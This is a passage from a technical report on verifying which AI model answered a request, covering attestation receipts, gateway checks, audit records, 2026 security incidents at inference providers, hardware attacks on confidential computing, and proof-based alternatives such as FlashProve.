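Adding a receipt to a response takes less than a millisecond if a company already uses confidential GPUs to protect its customers' prompts, because the large overhead of confidential mode is already there. If customers only want to know which model answered, the company would be using confidential mode just to produce receipts, so all of that overhead counts toward them.

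Some services would have a different budget:

- If demand rises and falls quickly, extra servers may run only briefly. A 61-second hash takes up 3% of the life of a server that runs for 34 minutes, as much as tuned confidential mode. Starting a confidential VM also takes time. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, an 8-billion-parameter service needed 158 to 182 seconds from reboot until it was ready.
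- If the company offers hundreds of adapters and one request in ten has to load one, at 0.2 seconds each, the average response takes 20 ms longer. If the server also has to hash the adapter each time, the average rises to about 140 ms.
- If the company wants a hardware quote for each response, the cost depends on the machine. At 50 ms per quote, attestation costs about as much as tuned confidential mode, and at 1.1 seconds it costs far more.

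The figures in this budget come from different machines and software. None of the studies measured a complete service that runs a confidential GPU, switches between adapters and signs a receipt for every answer. They also did not measure the checks described earlier, such as reading GPU slot labels or periodically hashing part of GPU memory. Reading a label should take almost no time. Hashing GPU memory could be slow if the engine has to copy the weights back to the CPU through the encrypted channel, so the hash should run on the GPU.

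Data on the slowest responses is also scarce. Wang and colleagues report only averages and medians, and Asad and Grunseid left attestation and VM startup out of their tests. A customer who needs a guaranteed response time should ask the provider for its 99th-percentile latency in confidential mode, measured during an attestation renewal and an adapter load.

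## Checking a receipt, directly or through a gateway

A client makes some of its checks before it sends a prompt and the rest after the answer arrives:

1. Get the expected software measurements and artifact digests from a source that the provider can't change unnoticed.
2. Verify the CPU and GPU evidence against the expected measurements.
3. Confirm that the evidence binds the receipt signing key.
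4. Send the request over an encrypted channel that ends in the attested environment.
5. When the answer and receipt arrive, verify the receipt's signature before reading its claims.
6. Hash the request and response bytes and compare the results with the receipt.
7. Compare the artifact digest with the expected one.
8. Check the nonce, time and identifier.
9. If any check fails, don't use the answer.

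Steps 2 and 3 can rely on cached results until those expire.

### Where expected digests come from

A provider that supplies both the evidence and the expected values can make any model pass. Phala therefore tells users of its TypeScript library never to copy a hash from the server and trust it from then on. The hash identifies the file that lists the gateway's containers and settings. Phala publishes it at least three days before each production rollout, with less notice for urgent changes, so that customers can review the release and add its hash to their own list of approved values.

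Another option is to put the expected values in the client. In *confidential processing* (2026), jer and extro describe how their company, sol pbc, does this for its journaling app, which sends some work to a model on a confidential server. The company compiles the values into each open-source release, so it can't change what the app accepts without shipping everyone a new version. The drawback is that updates take longer. In November 2026 the company introduced a server image that fixed two security flaws, but it had to keep running the old, flawed image while users updated their apps.

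A public log of approved values, such as Tinfoil's, allows faster updates because a client can accept any value in it. This works only if somebody reads the log and the provider can't rewrite it. According to jer and extro, sol pbc controls every key that signs its public records and plans to add a log held elsewhere.

The artifact digest must also come from an independent source. If the hospital in the earlier example took the manifest from the server that answered its question, it would learn only that the server was consistent with itself. It should instead store the digest `8c3f` when it tests and approves the medical model.

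### Tying the request to the attested machine

Ordinary HTTPS shows that a server controls a domain name, but the operator can point that name at any machine. The client therefore has to check that the connection uses a key listed in the attestation evidence. Phala's library refuses to send a request if the server's key for TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS, differs from the attested one. This check works only outside a browser, because JavaScript in a web page can't access the server's TLS key. The JavaScript can still check evidence and receipts, but it can't tie them to its own connection.

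In sol pbc's design, the server also signs a value that both ends derive from the live TLS session. Someone who has stolen only the TLS key should not be able to produce that signature.

A client that only needs to verify which model answered could skip this step, because the request hash in the receipt would reveal a changed prompt. But it would detect the change only after the prompt had reached the wrong machine.

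### AIR's four layers

Tsyrulnikov divides the checks on an AIR receipt into four layers. A client has to complete each layer before it starts the next.

| Layer | What the client checks | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure | Size, signature algorithm, content type and an empty unprotected header | `BAD_ALG` |
| 2. Signature | The signature over the protected header and the claims | `SIG_FAILED` |
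| 3. Claims | All 16 required claims are present, none is unknown or duplicated, and each has a valid format | `ZERO_MODEL_HASH` |
| 4. Policy | Expected model and platform, nonce, time and duplicates | `MODEL_HASH_MISMATCH` |

The client must treat the claims as a plain string of bytes until it has verified the signature, and only then decode them. Decoders are a common source of security bugs, and verifying first prevents an attacker without the signing key from sending malformed claims to the decoder.

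The second layer is stricter than the usual Ed25519 rules. An Ed25519 signature consists of a curve point R and a number S. Given the public key A, a fixed point B and the signed message M, the client computes k = SHA-512(R ‖ A ‖ M) and accepts the signature only if

[S]B = R + [k]A,

where [n]P means n copies of the point P added together. L copies of B add up to zero, where L is a known constant, so S and S + L both satisfy the equation. Without a further rule, anyone could turn one valid signature into a second one for the same receipt. AIR therefore requires S to be less than L. It also rejects certain degenerate public keys, because an attacker can construct a signature for any message under some of them.

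The public key has to come from the attestation evidence. Receipts in the *AI Attestation Receipts* format include a key, but that key establishes only the receipt's integrity, not who issued it.

In the fourth layer, a client compares the receipt's `model_hash` with an expected value, but AIR makes this comparison optional. If no one has configured an expected value, a receipt for any model can pass all four layers.

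None of the layers compares the request and response hashes with the actual text, either. The third layer checks only that each hash is 32 bytes long. An application that relies on the four layers alone could accept a genuine receipt for a different answer, so applications have to make this comparison themselves.

### The two assurance levels

A receipt that passes all four layers has reached the level that Tsyrulnikov calls AIR-local verification. Anyone with a key pair can produce such a receipt on an ordinary laptop. The higher level, end-to-end TEE assurance, also requires the client to validate the attestation document that the receipt cites. In addition to checking the key binding and freshness, the client has to:

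- compare every measurement register in the receipt with the same register in the document
- reject a receipt that leaves out a register the client's policy requires
- compare the measurements with an approved list
- reject a machine in debug mode or with outdated or revoked firmware.

The approved list is necessary because a server running modified software can report its own measurements accurately in the receipt. The required registers matter most on TDX, where AIR makes three mandatory (MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1). Two servers running different inference software can have the same values in all three, so the client should also require whichever of RTMR2 and RTMR3 identifies the inference software.

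Services have different policies on outdated firmware. AIR tells clients to reject it unless they have explicitly accepted the platform for non-production use. Cohere shows a warning for it on Intel machines and advises customers to review the related security advisories. Phala's *TCB and Claims* leaves the decision to the customer. The same machine could therefore pass under one service's policy and fail under another's, so customers should choose their own policy before they see a warning.

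AIR requires a client to state in its result which of the two levels it established. If a log records only "valid", an auditor can't tell later whether anyone examined the hardware evidence. The difference matters because receipts from Cyntrisec's implementation on TDX and GPU machines reach only the lower level. Neither level covers the GPU, so the client should report the GPU check separately.

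A status badge reaches neither level. Cohere, for example, warns customers not to treat the green shield as proof. Whether a customer uses an answer should depend on the result from their own client.

### One receipt that passes and one that fails

Suppose the hospital's client starts a session with the server that runs the medical model. The client verifies quote `72fb`, confirms that the quote contains the client's nonce and binds the signing key, and checks the GPU evidence. It then sends two questions, and the company's software mistakenly applies the legal adapter to the second.

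| Check | Question at 09:00 | Question at 09:04 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, signature and claim formats | Pass | Pass |
| Key, registers and firmware, using quote `72fb` | Pass | Pass |
| Request hash | `19ae`, matches | `4be1`, matches |
| Response hash | `d604`, matches | `a90c`, matches |
| Nonce, time and identifier | Pass | Pass |
| `model_id` | `acme-medical` | `acme-medical` |
| `model_hash`, expected to be `8c3f` | `8c3f` | `b35d` |
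| Result | Accept, with end-to-end TEE assurance | Reject with `MODEL_HASH_MISMATCH` |

The second receipt is accurate. The measured code recorded the adapter that the engine used, and the signature is valid. But the software copied `model_id` from the request, so a client that compared only names would have accepted the answer.

To find out what went wrong, the hospital looks up `b35d` in the company's published manifests. It belongs to the base model with the legal adapter, and its manifest differs from the one for `8c3f` only in the adapter's lines, which suggests that the wrong adapter was chosen. If `b35d` belonged to a new medical release, the hospital would still reject the answer until it had tested that release. A digest that matched no published manifest would be more worrying, because the company might be running a model it hadn't disclosed.

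The hospital should keep the rejected receipt. The company's server signed it, so it is good evidence if the hospital and the company later disagree about what happened.

Other failures have different likely causes:

| Failure | Possible cause | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence or key binding fails before the request | Wrong machine, unapproved software or revoked firmware | Send nothing |
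| Request hash differs | A gateway or software library changed the request | Reject the answer and compare the bytes sent with those logged |
| Response hash differs | The stream ended early, or someone altered the answer | Reject the answer and ask again |
| Old time or repeated identifier | A replayed receipt, or a wrong clock | Reject the answer and start a session with a new nonce |
| No receipt | A server fault, or an operator withholding it | Treat the answer as unverified |

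An automatic retry should go through the same checks and, as during a verifier outage, never fall back to an unattested service.

### Phala's gateway receipts

A customer who buys through a gateway has two servers to check. Phala's *Verify a Response* sets out a procedure for a gateway that runs in a TEE and forwards each prompt to a model server, which another company may operate:

1. Verify a new gateway quote that contains the client's nonce and binds the gateway's set of keys.
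2. Pin the connection to a TLS key from that set.
3. Fetch the receipt and verify its signature with a signing key from the same set.
4. Compare the request and response hashes with the exact bytes sent and received.
5. Find the entry about the model server in the receipt's log, fetch the session it cites, and verify that session's evidence.

A session is a record of the gateway's verified connection to the model server. It contains the server's identity, the evidence, the method that ties the connection to that server, and a list of claims about it. The session's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of the whole record, so the gateway can't swap in a different record after signing the receipt. The client must also check that the receipt's time falls within the session's validity period.

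A client that stops after the fourth step relies solely on the gateway's record that it checked the model server. Phala calls this entry an assertion by the attested gateway. It is more trustworthy than an ordinary company's promise because the gateway's code is public and its measurement shows which version is running. But the result of the check also depends on how the operator configured it.

*Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests such services every day, reported in May 2026 that another gateway, run by NEAR AI, verified its model servers but had no list of approved software. Any TDX machine with current firmware therefore passed. A separate client, hermes-agent, kept its own list of approved values and also compared the name of the model that answered with the name in the request. On 5 May, the name check caught Qwen3.5-122B-A10B answering in place of DeepSeek-V3.1.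 The check worked because the response gave the substitute's real name. If the server had falsely reported the requested name, the client would have needed a digest to detect the substitution.

Even Phala's full procedure doesn't usually identify the weights. Each claim in a session has a status of asserted, refuted or unknown, and a source that separates hardware proof from statements by the provider or operator. Phala says the claim about the origin of the model's weights "is not generally proven". It also warns that a genuine GPU report doesn't by itself show that the GPU belongs to the CPU that served the request.

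Phala's list of current sessions is public, so customers can read these claims before they send anything. A customer who wants to identify the weights needs a session whose evidence covers them, and one with a Tinfoil server may qualify. The gateway's source repository, Dstack-TEE's *private-ai-gateway*, includes a verifier for Tinfoil, and Tinfoil's measured boot configuration contains the weights' root hash. Phala's receipt has no field for this hash, so the client would have to find it in the session's evidence.

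Phala suggests that clients require hardware proof that a TEE served the request. A client that followed this policy literally would reject every answer from Privatemode, a provider in Phala's catalogue, because Privatemode reports the TEE claim as derived by the verifier.

Applications also have to run the check at the right time. Phala's library verifies a receipt only when the application calls a separate function. Its Private AI Proxy, a tool for coding agents, checks every receipt automatically, but only after delivering the answer. By then the agent may already have run a command based on that answer.

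Some attested gateways have no attested model server behind them. OpenGradient's *Private Inference* describes an enclave that forwards prompts to the ordinary APIs of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The enclave's signature proves that the text passed through the enclave, but the customer still has to trust the model company about which model wrote the text.

### How AEX records changes to requests and answers

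Many gateways add instructions to prompts or edit answers, so the model server's hashes no longer match the text the client sent and received. With AEX, each company that makes a change signs a record of it.

The client first hashes its own request. AEX normalizes the JSON before hashing, so spacing and field order don't affect the result. The client can hash the whole request, leave out certain top-level fields, or hash only a few named ones. In the last case, the hash also records which of the named fields were missing. If the client names `temperature` but doesn't set it, a gateway that adds a temperature of 1.5 will cause a mismatch.

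Suppose the hospital reaches the medical model through a gateway that adds a safety instruction to each prompt and removes patients' names from each answer. With invented digests, the signed records form this chain:

| Who signs | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Original request `2d7a` | Rewritten request `6b10` |
| Model company | Rewritten request `6b10` | Source output `90f4` |
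| Gateway | Source output `90f4` | Final output `e83c` |

The gateway puts these records in a final signed attestation. The hospital can compute `2d7a` and `e83c` from its own copies of the request and answer. It never sees the rewritten request or the source output, so for those it has to check the signatures and confirm that each record starts where the previous one ended.

Guan states that AEX doesn't prove a rewrite was correct or reasonable. In the first step, for example, the gateway could change the request to name a cheaper model, and the hospital would see only the digest `6b10`. The hospital can prevent this by refusing to let the gateway rewrite its requests, or it can ask the gateway for the rewritten request and hash it.

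For a streamed answer, AEX hashes each chunk C_i with its position i, then links the hashes in a chain. Leaving out some fixed labels, the formulas are

H_i = SHA-256(i ‖ C_i)

chain_0 = SHA-256(r ‖ e)

chain_i = SHA-256(chain_{i−1} ‖ H_i),

where r is the hash of the original request and e is the hash of the rewritten one. If nobody rewrote the request, e equals r. As with KNOX's chain of agent steps, any change to the sequence gives a different final value.

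A server can also sign checkpoints during the stream. If the stream breaks off at chunk 55 after a checkpoint at chunk 40, the client can verify that the first 40 chunks are genuine and that the answer is incomplete. An AIR receipt can't allow this partial check. But AEX forbids checkpoints once a gateway has rewritten the output, because a signature over the original chunks wouldn't cover the new ones. The client then can't verify any of the answer until it receives the final attestation.

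### When the first signer has no TEE

AEX works without a TEE. A model company can sign its outputs with an ordinary key and publish the matching public key on its website. The client needs its own list of companies it trusts, because anyone can publish a key.

An ordinary signature would expose many of the resellers described at the start of this report. A service that sold GLM-4-9B as "GPT-5" couldn't produce OpenAI's signature on the answers. But if the model company itself switched to a smaller model, its signatures would still be valid.

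| First signer | What a valid signature or chain shows | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The gateway returned this answer to this request | The gateway's account of where the answer came from |
| Model company without a TEE | The company signed the source output for this request | The company's statement about which weights it ran |
| Attested server that also signs artifact digests | Approved software produced the record and listed these artifacts | The hardware and the measured code |

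For the last row, the client should take the signing key from the attestation evidence instead of the website. AEX has no field for an artifact digest, so the server would have to put one in the response body. The client could then read it only if the gateway forwarded that part unchanged.

Guan suggests combining AEX with TEE attestation but hasn't done so. The prototype passed all 60 of its automated tests, which used a simulator in place of a real model service. It still needs independent implementations and shared test data to show that different companies' software would produce the same hashes.

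### Keeping records for a later audit

An auditor who wants to repeat the checks needs much more than the receipt:

| What to keep | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact request and response bytes, and any salts | To recompute the hashes |
| The raw attestation document and the GPU evidence | An AIR receipt contains only a hash of the document and nothing from the GPU |
| Certificates, revocation lists and firmware status from that day | Later data may list the same firmware as outdated |
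| The manifest and the approved values then in force | To see which artifacts the digest stood for and whether the client should have accepted them |
| The client's result, with its policy and assurance level | To see what the client checked at the time |

AIR sets no retention period. It is sensible to keep these records as long as the organisation keeps the answer. Many receipts share the same attestation document and manifest, so the organisation can store one copy of each for all of them.

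Customers shouldn't rely on the provider to keep the records. By default, Phala's library keeps only the latest 32 requests with receipts, and only while the program is running. At one request per second, that covers about half a minute. An outside auditor can't get an old receipt from the gateway without the API key used for the original request. The gateway's operator sets how long it keeps receipts, and by default the gateway doesn't store the text of requests or responses.

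Even with complete files, an auditor may suspect that someone backdated a receipt. The timestamped outside log suggested earlier would prove that the receipt existed by the time it was logged. The log is especially useful if someone steals the signing key, because receipts logged before the theft remain credible. Publishing only a hash of each receipt keeps the model names and usage times private.

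Tsyrulnikov points out that a log doesn't prove when the inference ran and can't detect a receipt that nobody submitted. Detecting missing receipts requires another rule. For example, the client could reject any answer that comes without proof that its receipt is in the log, or the server could sign a list of all its receipts at the end of each session.

To submit an AIR receipt to a log that uses the IETF's standard framework, the submitter also has to wrap it in a second signed statement containing the information the log requires. AIR v1 doesn't define that wrapper. Phala's gateway had no public receipt log in May 2026, when Dstack-TEE listed the feature as "not done".

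## How a valid receipt can still mislead

A client can make every check in the previous section and still draw a false conclusion. An intruder may have taken over the software after the hardware measured it, the prompt may have passed through another machine on the way, or the quote itself may be false.

Several incidents in 2026 involved failures of this kind. The reported harm was mostly stolen data, so the consequences for receipts must largely be inferred.

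### An intruder takes over the measured code

In November 2026 an attacker broke into NEAR AI, which hosts models in TEEs. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the inference engine inside those TEEs, to run code on one server and then reach other systems. The attacker took account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents that ran outside any TEE. On 8 November the attacker could also have read requests that the server was processing, including confidential ones. NEAR AI points out that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a flaw in the software running inside the TEE.

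Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, traces the breach to two mistakes. NEAR AI had set no password on SGLang's administrative functions, which include updating the weights of a running model, and a bug in the company's own proxy let an outsider reach those functions.

NEAR AI did not report altered answers or forged signatures. But an intruder who can run code in such a server could probably produce both. This is an inference from how receipts work, and the details depend on where the server keeps its signing key:

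- If the engine can read the key, the intruder can copy it and sign a receipt for any text, with any model digest, on any computer.
- If a separate program holds the key, the intruder may not be able to copy it, but can still give that program a false answer or the wrong adapter digest to sign.

Either way, the client's checks pass, because even a new quote repeats the measurements from before the break-in. A server that handles 50 requests a second signs 4.3 million receipts a day, and nothing in them would show which ones were false.

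The best warning before the attack came from public reviews by teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI and had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. According to Miller, teemoon noted in August that the administrative functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside requests from reaching them. It missed the bug in the proxy and did not notice that one of the functions could run code. Still, a cautious customer who read those reviews could have removed the image from its approved list.

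After a breach like this, customers should withdraw approval from the flawed image, discard every key bound to it, and mark receipts from the exposed period as unverified. They need dates and version numbers to do this. NEAR AI fixed all its inference servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project, but as of 10 November it had not named the affected SGLang versions, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). Customers of other companies that use SGLang therefore couldn't tell whether the servers they relied on had the same flaw. NEAR AI also had not said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day.

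No change to the receipt format would have prevented this. An operator can limit the damage by keeping the signing key in a small program in its own TEE and removing runtime weight updates from the production engine. The program can itself hash the request and the answer, but it still depends on the engine to report which weights produced the answer.

### Traffic that bypasses the protection

A receipt describes the server that signed it, but a prompt may pass through other machines first. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos tested this by sending AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web link and fake credentials, and watching for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three providers, none of which knew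 until Dragos told them. At the worst affected provider, the attackers took every request sent during certain periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so they were copying traffic as it arrived.

The gateway OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and withdrawing 125 endpoints from its "zero data retention" list, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had not named the three as of 1 December. Miller writes that they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter's list of providers' own security announcements includes an incident report from Phala. According to Miller's figures, OpenRouter's traffic to Phala fell from at least 40 billion tokens a day to zero after 11 November.

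Phala tells customers in *Private Inference* that every route returns an attestation report and a signed receipt. But according to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Citing Phala's incident report, Miller adds that the attacker also needed to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic passing through software in bypass mode.

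A valid receipt might not reveal such a bypass. Suppose an unprotected machine copies each prompt and forwards it unchanged to an attested server. The server signs a receipt, and both hashes match because copying doesn't alter the data. The receipt correctly identifies the model, but the user has lost the privacy that the TEE was supposed to provide. If the server that runs the model is also unprotected, no hardware evidence supports the digest either.

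The client can notice the problem before it sends anything, because the unprotected machine's connection key won't appear in the attestation evidence. A customer who comes through an ordinary gateway can't make this check, because their connection ends there. That customer can instead encrypt the prompt to a key inside the TEE, or plant fake credentials as Dragos did. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking network paths for providers that forward requests elsewhere.

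Operators should remove the bypass mode from production builds, so that software with the mode has a different measurement. If an unmeasured setting can switch it on, the protected and unprotected versions look the same in a quote.

An attacker can also exploit the software that manages TEEs from outside. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that on 31 May and 1 June 2026, an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud management API to change other people's confidential VMs. Phala fixed the bug and reversed the changes. A client with its own list of approved measurements should notice a change to measured software the next time it attests the server.

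Receipts would have exposed some of the other practices that Dragos found. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. If the model server had signed a hash of the request it received, customers would have seen that this request differed from the one they sent.

### Too few people examine the code

Attestation identifies code, but people still have to review that code. Miller reports that the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and the private inference reseller Venice has had only one professional audit, a 2025 review of the shared component dstack by the security firm zkSecurity. Miller knows of no private inference provider whose bug bounty program covers this software. Most bug reports therefore come from volunteers, who compare the public source code with the attestation evidence and look for ways the host could change what runs without changing the evidence.

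Volunteer reviewers can all miss the same flaw. Venice offers end-to-end encryption, in which the attested server encrypts each answer to a key that the user supplies. That key travels in a header outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites the header every time. A Venice insider, or anyone who broke into its servers, could therefore substitute another key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow publicly reported this flaw in November 2026. Volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed the same code four times since March without reporting it.

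The flaw matters for receipts because a request hash often covers only the body of a request, not its headers. The receipt would then be valid even if Venice had replaced the user's key and read the answer, and users are unlikely to notice if Venice does only that. If Venice also changed the answer, the response hash would no longer match, so a client that checked it would still know which text the server had signed. Putting the user's key inside the encrypted request and having the receipt cover it fixes the flaw. NEAR AI designed the flawed format and Phala kept it as a legacy option, so clients of either company should check which format they use.

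Professional audits find more, at least when a company pays for one before launch. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the system that Meta built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), it reports several vulnerabilities that broke the system's privacy model, all of which Meta has patched. A separate summary of the audit counts 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Some would also undermine a receipt:

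- The system loaded some configuration after the hardware had taken its measurements, so the host could change how approved software behaved.
- It accepted the firmware version that a machine reported, instead of the version in AMD's certificate.
- Clients supplied no nonce, so an attacker with a stolen connection key could keep using old evidence.

Trail of Bits concludes that any unmeasured input or missing check can become a vulnerability. In March 2026, another security firm, Cure53 (2026), published its test of ExpressVPN's AI service, which also runs in enclaves.

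An audit covers one version of the software, but an inference service may release a new image every few days. Customers should ask for the measurement of the audited image and compare it with the one in the live quote. If the two differ, customers need to know what changed.

### Missing registers, placeholder hashes and debug mode

A server running modified software can also produce a valid receipt by leaving out the optional register that would reveal the modification (RTMR2 or RTMR3 on TDX), unless the client requires that register.

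AIR uses the same field names for every platform, so `pcr3` contains RTMR2 on a TDX machine but the machine's access role on AWS Nitro. A developer who adapts a Nitro client for TDX without changing its list of required registers could require the wrong ones. The client should read `measurement_type` first, then apply the list for that platform.

Placeholder values are another risk. Tsyrulnikov gives the example of a service that fills `attestation_doc_hash` with a hash of its own signing key, and states that this receipt doesn't conform to AIR. But AIR's four layers of checks would accept it, because they test only the length of this field. Even 32 zero bytes would pass, since AIR rejects an all-zero value only in `model_hash`. A client will detect the placeholder when it looks for the quote, because no quote has that hash.

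A placeholder in `model_hash` is harder to spot if the client has no expected value to compare it with. The SHA-256 hash of empty input, which begins `e3b0c442`, is one value worth rejecting outright, because it would appear if a bug made the server hash an empty file instead of the manifest.

Debug mode lets the host inspect a confidential VM's memory, which holds the signing key. A TDX quote records whether debug mode is on, so the client can reject the machine if it is. The receipt's self-declared `security_mode` can't replace this check. Tsyrulnikov notes that the IETF's attestation working group dropped a similar claim from its token standard because it proved nothing.

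AIR could fix most of these problems by making the workload registers mandatory. The rules for placeholders and debug mode already exist, and clients need to apply them.

### Evidence relayed from another machine

Genuine evidence can come from a server that the client isn't talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines an encrypted connection with attestation. The client verifies a legitimate server, but an attacker diverts the connection, so the client encrypts its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

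The problem affects Meta's WhatsApp system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and one of the vulnerabilities is rated high severity. An IETF working group on attested connections is adding formal verification to its work on new standards, using mathematical proof to look for such flaws.

Relayed evidence threatens the privacy of a prompt more than the identity of the model. Suppose the hospital verifies server A but its connection ends at server B. B can read the drug-dose question, but it can't sign a receipt with A's key unless it has stolen that key. If B passes the question to A and returns A's genuine answer and receipt, the hospital still knows which model answered. If B runs a cheaper model instead, it can't produce a valid receipt. This holds only if the client checks that the receipt key is the one in A's quote. A client that relies on the connection alone can't be sure of the prompt's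 privacy or the model's identity.

The attack leaves few signs because the evidence is genuine and the connection works normally. Pinning an attested connection key lowers the risk but, given these results, may not remove it. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on which software is running rather than where the server is. Evidence of location would therefore help, but only if it covers the machine at the other end of the connection.

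### Attacks on the hardware

The most serious failures are in the hardware, because every other check depends on it. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that works against Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), these designs encrypt memory but don't guarantee that the processor reads the latest value. An attacker who controls the server's software and has brief physical access can exploit this with a device that costs under $200 to build.

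On an up-to-date TDX system, the researchers overwrote a virtual machine's launch measurement. A machine under an attacker's control could then pass attestation as an approved one. They also read a virtual machine's private memory, which in an inference server could include the receipt key. In another attack, they switched a machine into debug mode, then restored the original data so that the machine showed no sign of tampering. They demonstrated the memory reading and debug mode attacks only with TDX's default integrity setting.

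An earlier attack, TEE.fail (2025), recovered attestation keys from Intel hardware by reading memory traffic without changing it, then used the keys to sign false quotes. Such a quote can contain any measurements and any receipt key, so it passes all the client's checks on the CPU. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are out of scope for these products.

That reply is less reassuring for receipts than for many other uses of TEEs. A bank that rents a confidential VM from a large cloud company worries mainly about remote intruders. A customer who wants to know which model answered may be dealing with a small hosting company that would save money by running a cheaper model. If that company owns its machines, it has all the physical access it needs. If it rents them from a large cloud provider, it would need help from someone inside the data centre.

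Customers therefore have a reason to ask who controls the building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Proof of Cloud, a scheme that uses witnesses to link a TEE to a known cloud operator, even if the operator doesn't support such proofs. Attestation alone doesn't provide this link; the article found no real endorsement from the operator in Google Cloud's evidence for TDX or SEV-SNP.

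If a chip maker learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key, and customers should then recheck their archived evidence. Until then, their best protection is to require that the hardware be in a trusted location, or to test the answers themselves occasionally. Such tests don't depend on the hardware, so a large and repeated discrepancy would be a reason to investigate a service even if its receipts are all valid.

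### Matching symptoms to causes

A better receipt format could require the missing registers and cover the key that encrypts the answer. Stricter clients would catch placeholder hashes, debug mode and many bypassed servers. Preventing the NEAR AI breach would have required better code, while addressing DDRop requires better hardware or control over who can physically access the machine.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Where the remedy lies |
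|---|---|---|---|
| A security notice names software that signed valid receipts | An intruder may have controlled the engine | Compare archived measurements and times with the notice | Code |
| The server's connection key is not in the evidence | Traffic bypasses the TEE, or someone has diverted it | Stop before sending the prompt and request new evidence | Deployment and client |
| Someone uses credentials planted in a prompt | A machine on the route copied the prompt | Find which provider and route received those credentials | Deployment |
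| A measurement changes without a published release | Someone changed the virtual machine | Compare it with the release log and ask the operator | Deployment and client |
| The gateway can replace the key that encrypts answers | The key travels outside the encrypted request | Inspect the request format and what the receipt covers | Receipt and encryption format |
| A TDX receipt lacks `pcr3` or `pcr4` | The server left out a register that identifies its software | Read the register in the raw quote | Receipt format and client |
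| No quote matches `attestation_doc_hash` | A placeholder, or missing evidence | Request the raw quote and hash it | Server code and client |
| The quote has the debug flag set | The host can read the signing key | Reject the machine, whatever `security_mode` contains | Client |
| Evidence is valid but the server's location is unknown | Relayed evidence, or a machine open to physical attack | Ask for proof of the operator and data centre | Protocol and hardware |
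| The chip maker revokes a key or firmware version | A leaked attestation key or a hardware flaw | Appraise archived evidence again with current revocation data | Hardware |
| Receipts pass, but answers repeatedly fail a model audit | False evidence, compromised code or a serving bug | Repeat the audit on another attested server with the same manifest | Code or hardware |

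## Proofs and re-execution as alternatives to hardware receipts

A hardware receipt depends on the chip maker's keys and on measured code that correctly reports which weights the engine used. Cryptographic proofs and re-execution test whether a known set of weights produces the given output from the prompt, so they could expose a wrong adapter, a cache bug or a forged quote even when every signature is valid. Proofs can do this without revealing the weights, but they take far more computation than generating the answer. Re-execution takes much less computation than a proof, but the verifier needs the weights.

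### How FlashProve proves an answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype proof system that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. *Sable* (2026), a paper on another proof system, gives Maverick's size as 400.7 billion parameters, of which the model uses only 16.15 billion for each token.

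The process has four steps:

1. The provider encodes the weights, hashes the encoded values into a hash tree and publishes a commitment that fixes those exact weights.
2. After the service has answered a request, the provider's proving software recomputes the answer in integer arithmetic, with lookup tables for the non-linear steps.
3. The software commits to the intermediate results. A hash of the commitments then selects random points to check.
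4. The client checks those points using the proof, the prompt, the answer and the commitment to the weights.

A few random checks are enough because the encoding is a Reed–Solomon code. It uses k numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's value at n points, where n is larger than k. Two different polynomials with k coefficients agree at no more than k − 1 points, so if n = 4k, changing even one of the k numbers changes more than three-quarters of the stored values. The probability that ten random checks all miss the change is below 4⁻¹⁰, about one in a million.

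*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that the verifier of such a proof accepts if some weights W match the public commitment and make the public architecture A produce output y from prompt x. The client doesn't need to trust the hardware, the serving code or the proving software. But W is secret, so a provider could commit to weights that fit the declared architecture but require very little computation (the "computationally trivial weights" of the paper's subtitle). As with the digest of a secret model, users need a test result tied to the same commitment to know whether the model is any good.

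Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, report these figures for Maverick:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving in batches of 24 requests | 111 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Proving one request at a time | 17 tokens per second on one H100 |
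| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB per 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

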